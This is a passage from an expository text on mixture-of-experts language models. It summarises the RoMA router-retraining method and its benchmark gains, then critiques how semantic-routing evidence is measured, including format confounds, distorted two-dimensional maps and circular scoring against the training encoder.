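Researchers can also increase the agreement between routing and meaning and check whether the model improves. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, do this with a method called RoMA. It leaves the experts unchanged and retrains only the routers in the last few layers, using 49,000 questions. A separate encoder finds the three nearest neighbours of each question among those that the model already answers correctly. Training then minimises

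loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ W_ij · ‖r_i − r_j‖², summed over the neighbours j of question i

Here r_i is the routing of question i, formed by concatenating the weights from several layers. W_ij is larger for neighbours that are closer in meaning, and λ sets the strength of the second term, which pulls each question's routing towards that of similar questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Average accuracy before | Retrained routers, no neighbour term | RoMA |
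|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 67.6% | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 66.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.0% | 75.8% | 79.5% |

Averaged over eight benchmarks, RoMA added 8.6, 8.1 and 5.5 percentage points. Ordinary retraining of the routers accounts for a third to almost half of each gain, and the neighbour term adds the rest, between 3.7 and 4.7 points. With random neighbours, OLMoE averaged only 67.8%, so imitating arbitrary questions doesn't help.

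These gains come from changing the routing, so they are better evidence than any similarity score that semantic routing can be useful. But some of the benefit may come from giving similar routes to questions with the same format, rather than similar meanings. The training questions come from eight datasets, each with its own format, and encoders tend to place questions from the same dataset close together. Choosing neighbours at random from the same dataset would test this.

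Li and colleagues also conclude that the original routers fail to group similar questions. They base this on two-dimensional maps of one benchmark, in which the encoder's clusters appear scattered in the original routing and clear after RoMA. Such maps can badly distort neighbourhoods, so measuring neighbour overlap or trustworthiness in the full routing space would be more reliable. The conclusion is stronger than that of Li and Zhou, who earlier found that routing weights from unmodified models agreed moderately with human similarity ratings.

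The neighbour term can reach zero, its best value, without producing a high neighbour score. The term pulls similar questions together but doesn't push different ones apart, so it acts more directly on continuity than on trustworthiness. For the baking and cycling sentences, with one neighbour each, it is zero when all sentences on a topic have identical routes, but neighbour overlap is then only 0.50. It is also zero if all six sentences have the same route, which only the prediction loss discourages.

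If a router trained this way scored highly against the same encoder, the score would mostly show that the training had worked, because the loss rewarded the router for reproducing the encoder's neighbours. A router trained only to predict text gets no such signal, so any agreement beyond what the inputs and a random router produce was learned from predicting text. Similarly, the CKA of 0.78 between ViT-S and ViT-B came from their original training, and the rise to 0.96 came from steering towards a goal that the researchers set.

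The same caution applies to less direct training, such as Omi and colleagues' loss, which trains routers to preserve the angles between hidden states. A study of such a router should report its score before and after the extra training, on texts that the training didn't use. It should also use a reference that wasn't used in the training, preferably human judgements, because two encoders trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.
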